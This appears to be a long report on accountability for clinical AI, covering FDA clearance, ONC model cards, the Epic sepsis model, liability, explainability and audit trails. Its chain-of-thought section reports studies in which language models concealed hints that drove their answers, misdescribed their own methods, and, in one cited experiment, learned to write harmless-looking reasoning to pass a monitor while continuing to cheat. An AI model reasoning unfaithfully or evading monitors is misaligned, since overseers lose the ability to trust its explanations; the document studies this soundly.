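Even if the FDA clears a device, there may be little evidence that it helps patients. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, companies using this route do not have to produce independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. Of 1,357 cleared devices, Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually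 tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 to registered prospective trials and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed studies that public databases did not link to a device, but only a large number of missed studies would change the conclusion.

### The federal model card comes and goes

Until now, American hospitals have had another source of information about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the programme that certifies electronic health-record systems. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that providers need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Developers therefore want their systems certified.

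ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers to describe the predictive tools they supplied with certified systems. JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* gives the compliance date as 31 December 2024. Developers had to disclose 31 "source attributes" covering how they had built, validated and maintained each tool. This disclosure is often called a model card. A hospital considering buying the deterioration score could have used its card to check whether anyone had tested the score on similar patients.

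In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have abolished the model cards and removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still abolishes the model cards. The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that developers no longer have to provide any source attributes or follow the rule's risk-management requirements. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

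ONC says the proposed rule will reduce costs and support innovation. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC also argued that nobody had shown that model cards are clinically useful. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) defended the cards by comparing them to nutrition labels. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) objected that the government was weakening the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record systems.

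ONC is probably right that a doctor with a full waiting room does not read a 31-item card. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it, which left little time to show that the cards were useful. A hospital committee choosing software is also more likely to read the cards than a doctor seeing a patient, and the cards could help the committee decide what to buy even if they are not useful in clinical care.

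The final rule removes the source attributes for alerts based on medical evidence as well as those for predictive tools. One of these attributes was the alert's source of funding. Certified systems will not have to provide it, so a doctor who receives a sponsored alert like Practice Fusion's may not be able to find out who paid for it.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. A large hospital chain can probably insist on a model card, but a two-doctor practice probably has to accept whatever its supplier offers. The National Law Review notes that FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws may still apply to developers of predictive tools.

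### The Epic Sepsis Model

A hospital that relies on a developer's own tests can be badly misled. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, developed a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of hospitals used the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

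They examined 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms, so the researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%.

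Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their own hospital, as customers should before using it. That is a fair technical point, but it makes each hospital responsible for finding out whether the product works there. A small rural hospital may not have the staff that a university hospital has to do this.

The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. In 2024 another University of Michigan study found that the original version did about as well as chance when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from data recorded after doctors had begun to suspect an infection.

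Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) says that the model avoided FDA clearance because hospitals deployed it as clinical decision support, which left only the hospitals to govern it. Under the FDA's current guidance, that label would not exempt a sepsis alert. The agency took the same position in 2022, and in 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis. But a developer that disagrees with the guidance can keep selling its product until the FDA acts.

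### Who checks a model after launch?

A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it. If a hospital starts admitting older patients or buys a new laboratory machine, for example, a formula that fitted last year's records may no longer fit this year's. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, recommends that hospitals keep tracking missing data, how often staff override a model, and its accuracy for different groups of patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of monitoring "algorithmovigilance", modelled on "pharmacovigilance", the monitoring of drugs for side effects.

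It is hard to tell how many hospitals have clinicians oversee AI systems after deployment. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, claims that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". He bases this on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all had involved doctors before deployment, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterward.

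The review measured what researchers wrote in their papers. Someone writing about how a hospital built and launched a model has little reason to describe a committee that met about it a year later, and may have published before any such committee existed. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and had reported everything, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be compatible with about one deployment in five having it. The finding is a good reason to ask hospitals how they oversee these models, but it doesn't show that they have no oversight.

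In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. These figures are self-reported and could include hospitals that tested only before launch, so the share that keeps checking may well be lower. Oversight in American hospitals therefore looks patchy, but the claim that it ends when the software goes live is too strong.

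### When a patient sues

Suppose the score in the opening case had been low instead of high, and wrong. The doctor had meant to admit the patient but sent him home after seeing the score, and the patient died that night. His widow could sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer, and she would have to prove something different against each.

To win a claim against the doctor, the widow must show that a reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently and that this would have saved her husband. Following software is not negligent in itself, but it is not a complete defence either. If the husband was struggling to breathe, the doctor could hardly justify relying on the score. If his condition was ambiguous and the score had a good record, the doctor has a better argument for having relied on it. If the doctor had instead rejected a correct warning, the widow's lawyer could show the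 jury when the warning appeared.

Few courts have decided cases about injuries involving clinical AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found only 51 decisions about physical injuries connected with software of any kind, and most did not involve AI. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

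In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor choosing a drug dose for a cancer patient. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose gave the doctor no similar protection. This is surprising because lawyers have usually assumed that doctors are safest from liability when they do what most doctors do.

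In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but 50% of participants sided with the patient when AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% did when AI had spotted it. In a second story, about lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the software raised false alarms, which is another use for an error profile.

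These participants read a short story alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and listen to a judge's instructions, and many claims settle before a jury sees them. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what doctors and their insurers have reason to fear than of how real claims end. A radiologist who knows a rejected alert may be used against her could start following alerts she believes are wrong.

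### The hospital and the developer

A hospital usually answers for the negligence of the doctors it employs. In many states it can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining equipment. The widow could ask whether anyone had tested the score on local patients. Since the Epic study, a hospital would find it harder to claim that it had no reason to test. If a test reveals a problem and nobody fixes it, the result becomes evidence against the hospital. But a hospital that avoids testing for this reason risks being found careless for not testing.

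The developer is the hardest of the three to sue. The widow would normally argue that its product was defective or came without adequate warnings. Some courts have doubted whether software is a "product" at all, and a developer can argue that it only had to warn the doctor, who was supposed to use her own judgment. Such claims can still succeed. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that a badly designed ordering screen had led doctors to think they had scheduled care when they had not.

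The FDA's treatment of a product also affects these claims. Federal law blocks many state lawsuits over devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. It usually does not block lawsuits over devices cleared through 510(k), and software exempt from device regulation gets no such protection. A developer that avoids FDA supervision can therefore still be sued, but only by people who find out that its software was involved.

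The EU is making these claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the injured person to prove.

Regulators can also act when no patient has been injured. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a generative AI system that summarises patients' conditions. He alleged that the company had probably misled its customers by advertising a severe hallucination rate (the rate of serious invented statements) of less than one in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures if it advertises them. The settlement directly benefited the hospitals,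 but a patient whose summary contained an error would have to bring her own case.

### Does a signature settle responsibility?

Many organisations say that the clinician who signed off on a decision is responsible for it. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. One advantage of this approach is that the patient knows whom to ask. Another is that a doctor who expects to be questioned has a reason to think before signing.

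But organisations expect too much of the signature. It doesn't stop the widow from suing the hospital or the developer as well, and it proves that the doctor accepted the decision but not that she reviewed the score, or even noticed it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls a nominal human in the loop insufficient when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time to question outputs, or receive too many recommendations. A doctor in that position is close to the "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

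The widow's case shows how a doctor's signature can hide the other people responsible. The note records the doctor's findings and her decision to discharge the patient, but not the model's score. The widow's lawyer sees a doctor who sent a sick man home for no apparent reason, and sues the doctor. Unless the doctor mentions the score, nobody asks the hospital whether it tested the model, and the model goes on scoring other patients. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The widow could win her case against the doctor without bringing about any of the other three.

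The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a more demanding approach in its October 2026 framework for agentic AI with clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The doctor had authority over the discharge, the hospital decided to install the score, and the developer may have been the only one who knew where it tended to fail. All three therefore bear some accountability under these criteria. However, the framework is not binding and would be harder to apply than a rule that blames whoever signed.

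### Where case-by-case approval ends

Some systems can now prepare an order or carry it out, and then there may be no signature to point to. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide clinical AI into five levels according to what the software may do and whether a person authorises each action. The examples here apply their levels to the antibiotic in the opening case:

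| Level | What the software does | Example | Who approves the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Presents information | Shows the patient's test results and the hospital's guideline | The doctor |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends | Suggests an intravenous antibiotic | The doctor |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action and waits | Fills in the order for the doctor to release | The doctor, for this patient |
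| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits | Adjusts the dose by itself when kidney tests change | Whoever set the limits, in advance |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts its approach | Chooses, changes and stops the antibiotic | Nobody, for the individual decision |

At A2, a person must give explicit and informed authorisation for each patient before the software can act, a requirement that ends at A3. The levels apply to a particular task in a particular workflow, so the same product could be at A1 for choosing a drug and at A3 for adjusting the dose. Liu and Liu do not treat a higher level as progress, and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice.

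The scheme is a proposal, and its examples do not show that delegated action is safe or that two hospitals would classify the same system the same way. The word "informed" will probably cause the most disagreement. If a doctor releases 60 prepared orders in five minutes, the hospital would still describe the system as A2, but the software is in effect working at A3 for most of those patients.

Once a system reaches A3, a hospital cannot sensibly blame the doctor on duty for an order she never saw. Responsibility should fall on the people who decided the software could act alone, set its limits and were supposed to notice when it went wrong. Liu and Liu propose that each hospital write this down in two documents, one covering what the software may do and under what conditions, and the other covering the evidence that it can do so safely there.

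Delegated action could leave a better record than advice does. If software changes a dose by itself, the hospital's system has to record an order that no doctor entered, and a supervisor can ask where it came from. At A1, where the software only advises, the doctor enters the order herself, and the record may look the same as if she had never seen the recommendation.

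## Do explanations make AI-assisted decisions accountable?

If the supervisor in the opening hospital case learns that the doctor saw a high risk score, he will probably ask why it was high. European law gives some people a right to an explanation, and the FDA's independent-review criterion depends on whether a doctor can examine the basis of a recommendation. But "explanation" can mean at least three things, and each lets the supervisor check something different.

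### Three explanations of one score

The score could come from a model simple enough to read. Suppose it adds two points each for fast breathing and low oxygen, and one each for a fast pulse, a high temperature and low blood pressure. A score of five or more counts as "high". This patient scored six because he had everything except low blood pressure. The supervisor can add up the points himself. If the doctor's note gives a normal 16 breaths a minute, the supervisor can see that the model used a wrong figure and that the correct score was four. He can also object to the rule, perhaps because this patient has a lung disease that always keeps his oxygen low.

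If the score comes from a model that combines thousands of inputs, the hospital may offer a post hoc explanation, such as a list that attributes most of the score to breathing rate and oxygen. Some methods produce this list by building a second, simpler model that approximates the original's predictions. The supervisor can check that the patient was breathing fast, but not whether the simpler model is accurate for this patient. The list may also identify the wrong input. For example, if worried staff order more blood tests for patients who breathe fast, the list may attribute the score to breathing rate when the model was relying on the number of tests.

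A language model could instead read the patient's record and write that his risk is high because he is breathing fast, needs extra oxygen and has pneumonia in both lungs. Researchers call such step-by-step text a chain of thought. The supervisor can check each fact and judge whether the argument is medically sound, but he can't tell from the text whether the argument produced the answer. The answer may have depended more on a nurse's remark in the record that the patient "looks terrible".

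### The case for models people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, nobody would need the model, so every post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are.

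Rudin also denies that complicated models are always more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, simple models often do about as well. COMPAS, the sentencing program in the Loomis case, uses more than 130 factors. A model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could check those rules in a minute. COMPAS needs so many entries that if clerks mistype 1% of them, nearly three forms in four will contain a mistake.

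A readable model can also reveal an error that accuracy figures hide. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively, but a hospital that relied on it to send asthma patients home would have endangered them. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that they couldn't see.

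Rudin suggests banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well, or at least requiring sellers to report how accurate readable alternatives are. The reporting requirement seems easy to defend, since it would let a hospital see how much accuracy it gains by using an unreadable model. The case for readable models is harder to make for images and free text. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in analysing images, and no readable model can yet do what a large language model does.

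A readable model doesn't necessarily help people make better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them. A supervisor with an hour to spare might be better at noticing such mistakes than a doctor on a busy ward.

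### The case for testing instead

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London, like Chesterman, compares clinical AI with treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, evidence that something works matters more than an explanation of why. He would limit each AI system to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be reliable.

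Medical history also gives good reason to distrust plausible explanations. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats were associated with sudden death. The reasoning was sensible, but a randomised trial found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

However, most clinical AI has not met the standard this comparison implies. Researchers test new drugs on patients, but Lunde found evidence of such testing for almost no cleared AI devices. A model's performance can also change from one hospital to the next, as happened with Epic's sepsis model. And a test on old records would not have caught the asthma error, because those records contain the same misleading pattern. London's argument is a good reason to use an opaque model that has done well in trials, but not to use one that a developer has tested only on past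 data.

### What a heat map leaves out

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also put testing first. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), they argue that post hoc explanations cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. One common kind is a heat map, like the highlighted X-rays that did little to protect clinicians from biased models in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. If a heat map colours the lower left lung, the doctor learns that this area influenced the model's output, but not whether the cause was, say, fluid or a quirk of the image. She is likely to assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself, and so become more confident for no good reason.

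Rudin gives an example from outside medicine in which two heat maps for one picture looked almost the same, though one was supposed to explain why the picture showed a Siberian husky and the other why it showed a flute.

Ghassemi and colleagues still think explanations can help developers find faults and help auditors examine a system as a whole, but they object to offering explanations as reassurance at the bedside. Rudin agrees that post hoc explanations are weak but would replace the model where possible, while Ghassemi and colleagues would test it more thoroughly.

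### Does stated reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

A language model's stated reasoning reads much more like a doctor's own account than a heat map does, and many researchers treat it as a true account of how the model worked. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from April 2024 to June 2025. About 22% relied on the stated reasoning in this way, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

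Barez and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning is not enough without further checks. In one of their examples, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined memorised approximate sums with more exact calculation. When they asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the digits and carried the one, the method taught in school.

In a common test, researchers give a model a question with a hint suggesting a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues cite 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

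*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. When the hint named a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter with the wrong diagnosis. The supervisor could then read a medical argument for that diagnosis and see no sign that the model took the diagnosis from the letter.

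Another test by Afolabi and colleagues is less convincing. They had each model quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blacked out one quoted passage at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take to mean that most steps did not matter. But a patient with pneumonia may have a fever, a cough and a cloudy X-ray, and a good doctor would usually reach the same diagnosis without one of those facts. They also say that the deletions helped more often than they harmed. They base this on the rate at which wrong answers became right, but each model had given only 8 to 14 wrong answers. Across all 100 questions, accuracy fell slightly.

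In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed facts in medical questions and checked whether the models' reasoning changed too. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute kind and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, 72.9% of such changes neither appeared in the reasoning nor altered the answer.

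Two doctors checked 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so the models were mostly not wrong to keep their answers. A model can also use a patient's age without restating it. But Xu and colleagues found two other signs that the reasoning had little effect on the answers. Corrupting it hardly changed most models' accuracy, and the nine models they tested without it were typically about as accurate. They call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it did not drive the answer, but they do not claim that it misled anyone.

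These were mostly small models, and some could probably answer exam questions from memory. According to Barez and colleagues, models may depend more on written reasoning when a task is difficult, so what a model writes about a puzzling patient could more accurately reflect how it reached its answer. Nobody has yet shown this for real patients.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a model's explanation may be incomplete rather than false when it leaves out a hint. They tested mainly small models on non-medical questions. In many of their tests, removing reasoning that had not mentioned the hint still changed the answer in over 20% of cases, so the reasoning must have influenced the answer. When they repeated questions in which the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of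 the time. The other models stayed below 50%, and repetition made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

This is a fair correction to the view that stated reasoning is worthless, but for a reviewer, an incomplete explanation can be as bad as a false one. The supervisor has only one explanation, not 16, and if it omits the referral letter that decided the matter, he will investigate the wrong thing however carefully he reads. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. To find out whether it did, someone has to change something and run the model again.

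Trying to solve the problem by rewarding models for reasoning that looks good to a reviewer could backfire. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that passed a monitor's inspection. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

### Is a doctor's reasoning any less hidden?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of AI apply a double standard. Doctors and judges rely partly on hunches they cannot inspect, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations, but people still accept them. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an AI system should have to give the same kind of practical reasons, but not a full account of its inner workings.

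There is good evidence that people misreport their reasons. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give each person the rejected photograph and asked why that person had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made.

One reply to this "equal opacity" argument is that people who give a reason also commit themselves to it. If the doctor tells her supervisor that she admits anyone with low oxygen, she can expect criticism if she sends the next such patient home, so she has a reason to do what she said. Later experiments partly support this. People who had unwittingly defended a photograph they had not chosen tended to choose it when asked again, and in a similar study of political opinions the effect lasted at least a week. A post hoc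 explanation has no such influence on the model it describes, so if it attributes an output to the wrong input, the error will probably recur unless a developer notices.

The reply gives a good reason to trust what people say about their future decisions, but the supervisor is reviewing a past one. It also depends on somebody noticing when the doctor is inconsistent, which is hard when she sees hundreds of patients.

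Barez and colleagues point out that people can check a doctor's explanation by questioning her and comparing her answers with the test results. They add that researchers may be able to examine a model's internal workings in a way that nobody can examine a doctor's thinking, although current methods are costly and hard to apply to large models. Even if people and models are equally opaque, that seems a better reason to check doctors more carefully than to check software less.

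Müller doubts that anyone needs an AI system to explain its own reasoning. He thinks the system's users need to be able to explain the decisions they base on it. Even a fully readable score would not guarantee that, since doctors may not notice its influence on their decision.

### Can an algorithm be easier to examine than a person?

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect. A hospital that suspects a doctor of taking women's chest pain less seriously cannot repeat a consultation with only the patient's sex changed. If asked, the doctor will probably deny it, perhaps sincerely. But the hospital can run a model twice on the same record, changing only the sex. It can also find out which outcome the developer trained the model to predict and which data the developer used.

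In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the algorithm predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

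The researchers needed the scores, the costs that the algorithm was predicting, and separate information about how ill the patients were. They did not have to explain any individual score. But the algorithm did not use race as an input, so the simple test of changing a patient's recorded race would have found nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on such records, and want the law to require them. If a vendor has replaced the model and the hospital kept only the final treatment decisions, nobody can repeat the test. Patients can also receive unequal care even when the model passes every test. Doctors might ignore high scores more often for women, for example, so the hospital also has to examine what doctors did with the scores.

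### What is the reviewer trying to do?

Much of the disagreement arises because reviewers have different jobs. A supervisor who must judge whether one patient's treatment was justified needs reasons that apply to that patient. The score's good test results may justify the doctor's general trust in it, but they cannot show that it was right about that patient. A readable model lets the supervisor check the calculation, so Rudin's case is most persuasive here.

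A language model's argument might help justify a doctor's decision even if the model did not use that argument to reach its answer. It can do so if she has checked every fact in it and is prepared to defend it as her own. Barez and colleagues mention a similar view, that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis the model reached another way. They warn that she may trust the model too much as a result, and that the explanation may hide an error that affects many other patients.

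Explanations are of little use to a regulator who suspects that the score fails older women. She could read 500 of them and find each one sensible. She needs predictions and outcomes for many patients, which she can use to find the pattern whether or not anyone can interpret the model. For her purposes, London, Ghassemi and Kleinberg have the better arguments.

Once a pattern of errors has been found, someone has to fix it, and error rates alone won't reveal the cause. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find faults in the data, then correcting those faults. An imperfect post hoc explanation can also help, because an engineer can test it before acting on it. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word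 "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine and not anything in the patient's chest. Rudin thinks even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this. The engineers could then cover the word and measure how much accuracy the network lost.

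## What records and disclosures would let a reviewer judge a decision?

To rerun a model on a patient's data, a supervisor has to know which version the hospital was using and which data the model received. To learn how the model's score affected the doctor, he also has to know what she had planned before she saw it. Doctors forget their first thoughts and companies replace their models, so someone has to record the version, the data and the doctor's initial plan at the time.

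### An audit trail for one recommendation

In the opening hospital case, a doctor saw a high risk score and admitted a patient she had meant to send home. An adequate record of that decision would have nine entries:

| Entry | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | Deterioration score, version 3.2 | Which model produced the score, and can anyone run it again? |
| **Inputs** | Breathing rate, oxygen and the other figures used, with times | Were the facts correct and up to date? |
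| **Display** | A panel reading "high risk", on screen from 10:42 | What could the doctor have seen before she decided? |
| **Judgment before** | Send home on tablets | What would she probably have done without the score? |
| **Judgment after** | Admit for intravenous treatment | Did she change her mind after seeing it? |
| **Reason** | "Rechecked his oxygen because of the score; it had fallen" | Did she assess the score or simply follow it? |
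| **Threshold** | A hospital committee set "high" at five points | Who decided when doctors should get a warning? |
| **Funding** | The hospital paid; no outside sponsor | Did anyone who profits from the treatment pay for the prompt? |
| **Outcome** | Went home well after three days | What happened to the patient? |

The doctor would have to write only two of these entries, her first plan and her reason. The hospital's computers could record the version, inputs, display and final order automatically. The threshold and the funder rarely change, so the hospital could record them once for each version of the software.

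The outcome is the easiest entry to misread. This patient recovered after stronger treatment than the doctor had planned, so his recovery is consistent with both a correct warning and a false alarm. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, a 2026 paper on auditing clinical AI, proposes judging each decision on the evidence available when the system made it, to avoid hindsight. It also proposes checking for unsafe steps that led to an acceptable final diagnosis, which a reviewer would miss by checking only the outcome.

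Some developers are already designing records like this. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for clinical AI agents, has fields for what triggered the software, the data it saw, the evidence it used, the sign-offs required and the action that followed. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave to each option. Doctors could use this record to review a missed diagnosis step by step, as they do at hospital meetings about cases that went badly. But the researchers evaluated the agent only on past cases, so they don't know how clinicians would use the record, how much the reviews would cost, or whether patients would benefit.

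A doctor's reason for overriding a recommendation is harder to record in a useful form. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five reasons. The clinician may know something that is not in the chart, disagree with the recommendation on the same facts, lack time, have to follow a hospital protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the advice. A supervisor would respond differently to each. Clinicians do not usually label their overrides this way, and few would volunteer that they lacked a skill, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring the reason from patterns across many decisions.

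A recorded acceptance can be even less informative. In one example, an experienced doctor checks a patient's kidney function and potassium before accepting a recommended heart drug, while a less experienced clinician accepts it because she accepts 95% of recommendations. The two decisions would look the same in a log that recorded only "accepted".

Singh and colleagues also record how the clinician's organisation gets paid, since referring a patient to a specialist may earn it money under one contract and cost it money under another. A reviewer could use that entry alongside the one on who funded the software. The researchers work for Altitude, a company that wants to use overrides to improve its recommendations, and have not yet reported whether their predictions hold. Their record has no entry for what the clinician thought before seeing the advice.

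### What only a before-and-after record can show

Suppose a hospital keeps the full record for 1,000 diagnoses and later establishes the right answer in each case. Its clinicians were right at first in 800 cases, and the AI was right in 900. If the clinicians' first answers were equally good whether or not the AI was right, the figures might look like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
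| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clinician right at first | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Clinician right at the end | 810 | 56 | 866 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 86.6%, so the hospital has good reason to keep the software. But 24 patients received a wrong diagnosis after their clinician had first made the right one.

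If the hospital kept only final diagnoses and outcomes, it would see 866 correct answers. It might compare them with last year's 80% and conclude that the software had helped 66 patients and harmed nobody. If it also logged the AI's answers, it would find 44 cases in which the AI and the clinician were both wrong. The clinician was wrong from the start in 20 of those and right at first in the other 24, but the hospital can tell the two groups apart only if it knows the clinician's first answers.

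The full record also shows 90 patients whose clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis although the AI was right. The hospital would need to respond to the two groups differently. If most of the 24 were over 80, it could warn clinicians about that age group or switch the software off for it. For the 90, it might need to train clinicians or change how the software presents its advice.

The hospital could ask some clinicians to answer twice with no AI advice in between, to measure how often they abandon a right answer without the software's influence. But asking clinicians for a first answer may commit them to it and make them slower to change it. The record would then understate how much the software influences clinicians who use it without giving a first answer.

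### Disclosing more when there is reason to

A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, and a developer may have a legitimate reason to keep part of its model secret. Cofone and Strandburg, who propose starting with a system's error profile, set out how a regulator could require more from there. For the deterioration score, the stages might be:

1. The hospital publishes how often the score flags patients in each group, how often it is wrong in each direction, and how anyone worked this out.
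2. If the score misses far more older women than men, the hospital or developer has to justify the difference.
3. If the justification is poor, they disclose more, such as the data sources, what the model predicts, where doctors should not use it, or code with the sensitive parts removed.
4. Anything that rivals could copy or patients could exploit goes only to an independent auditor, a regulator, or experts bound by a court order.

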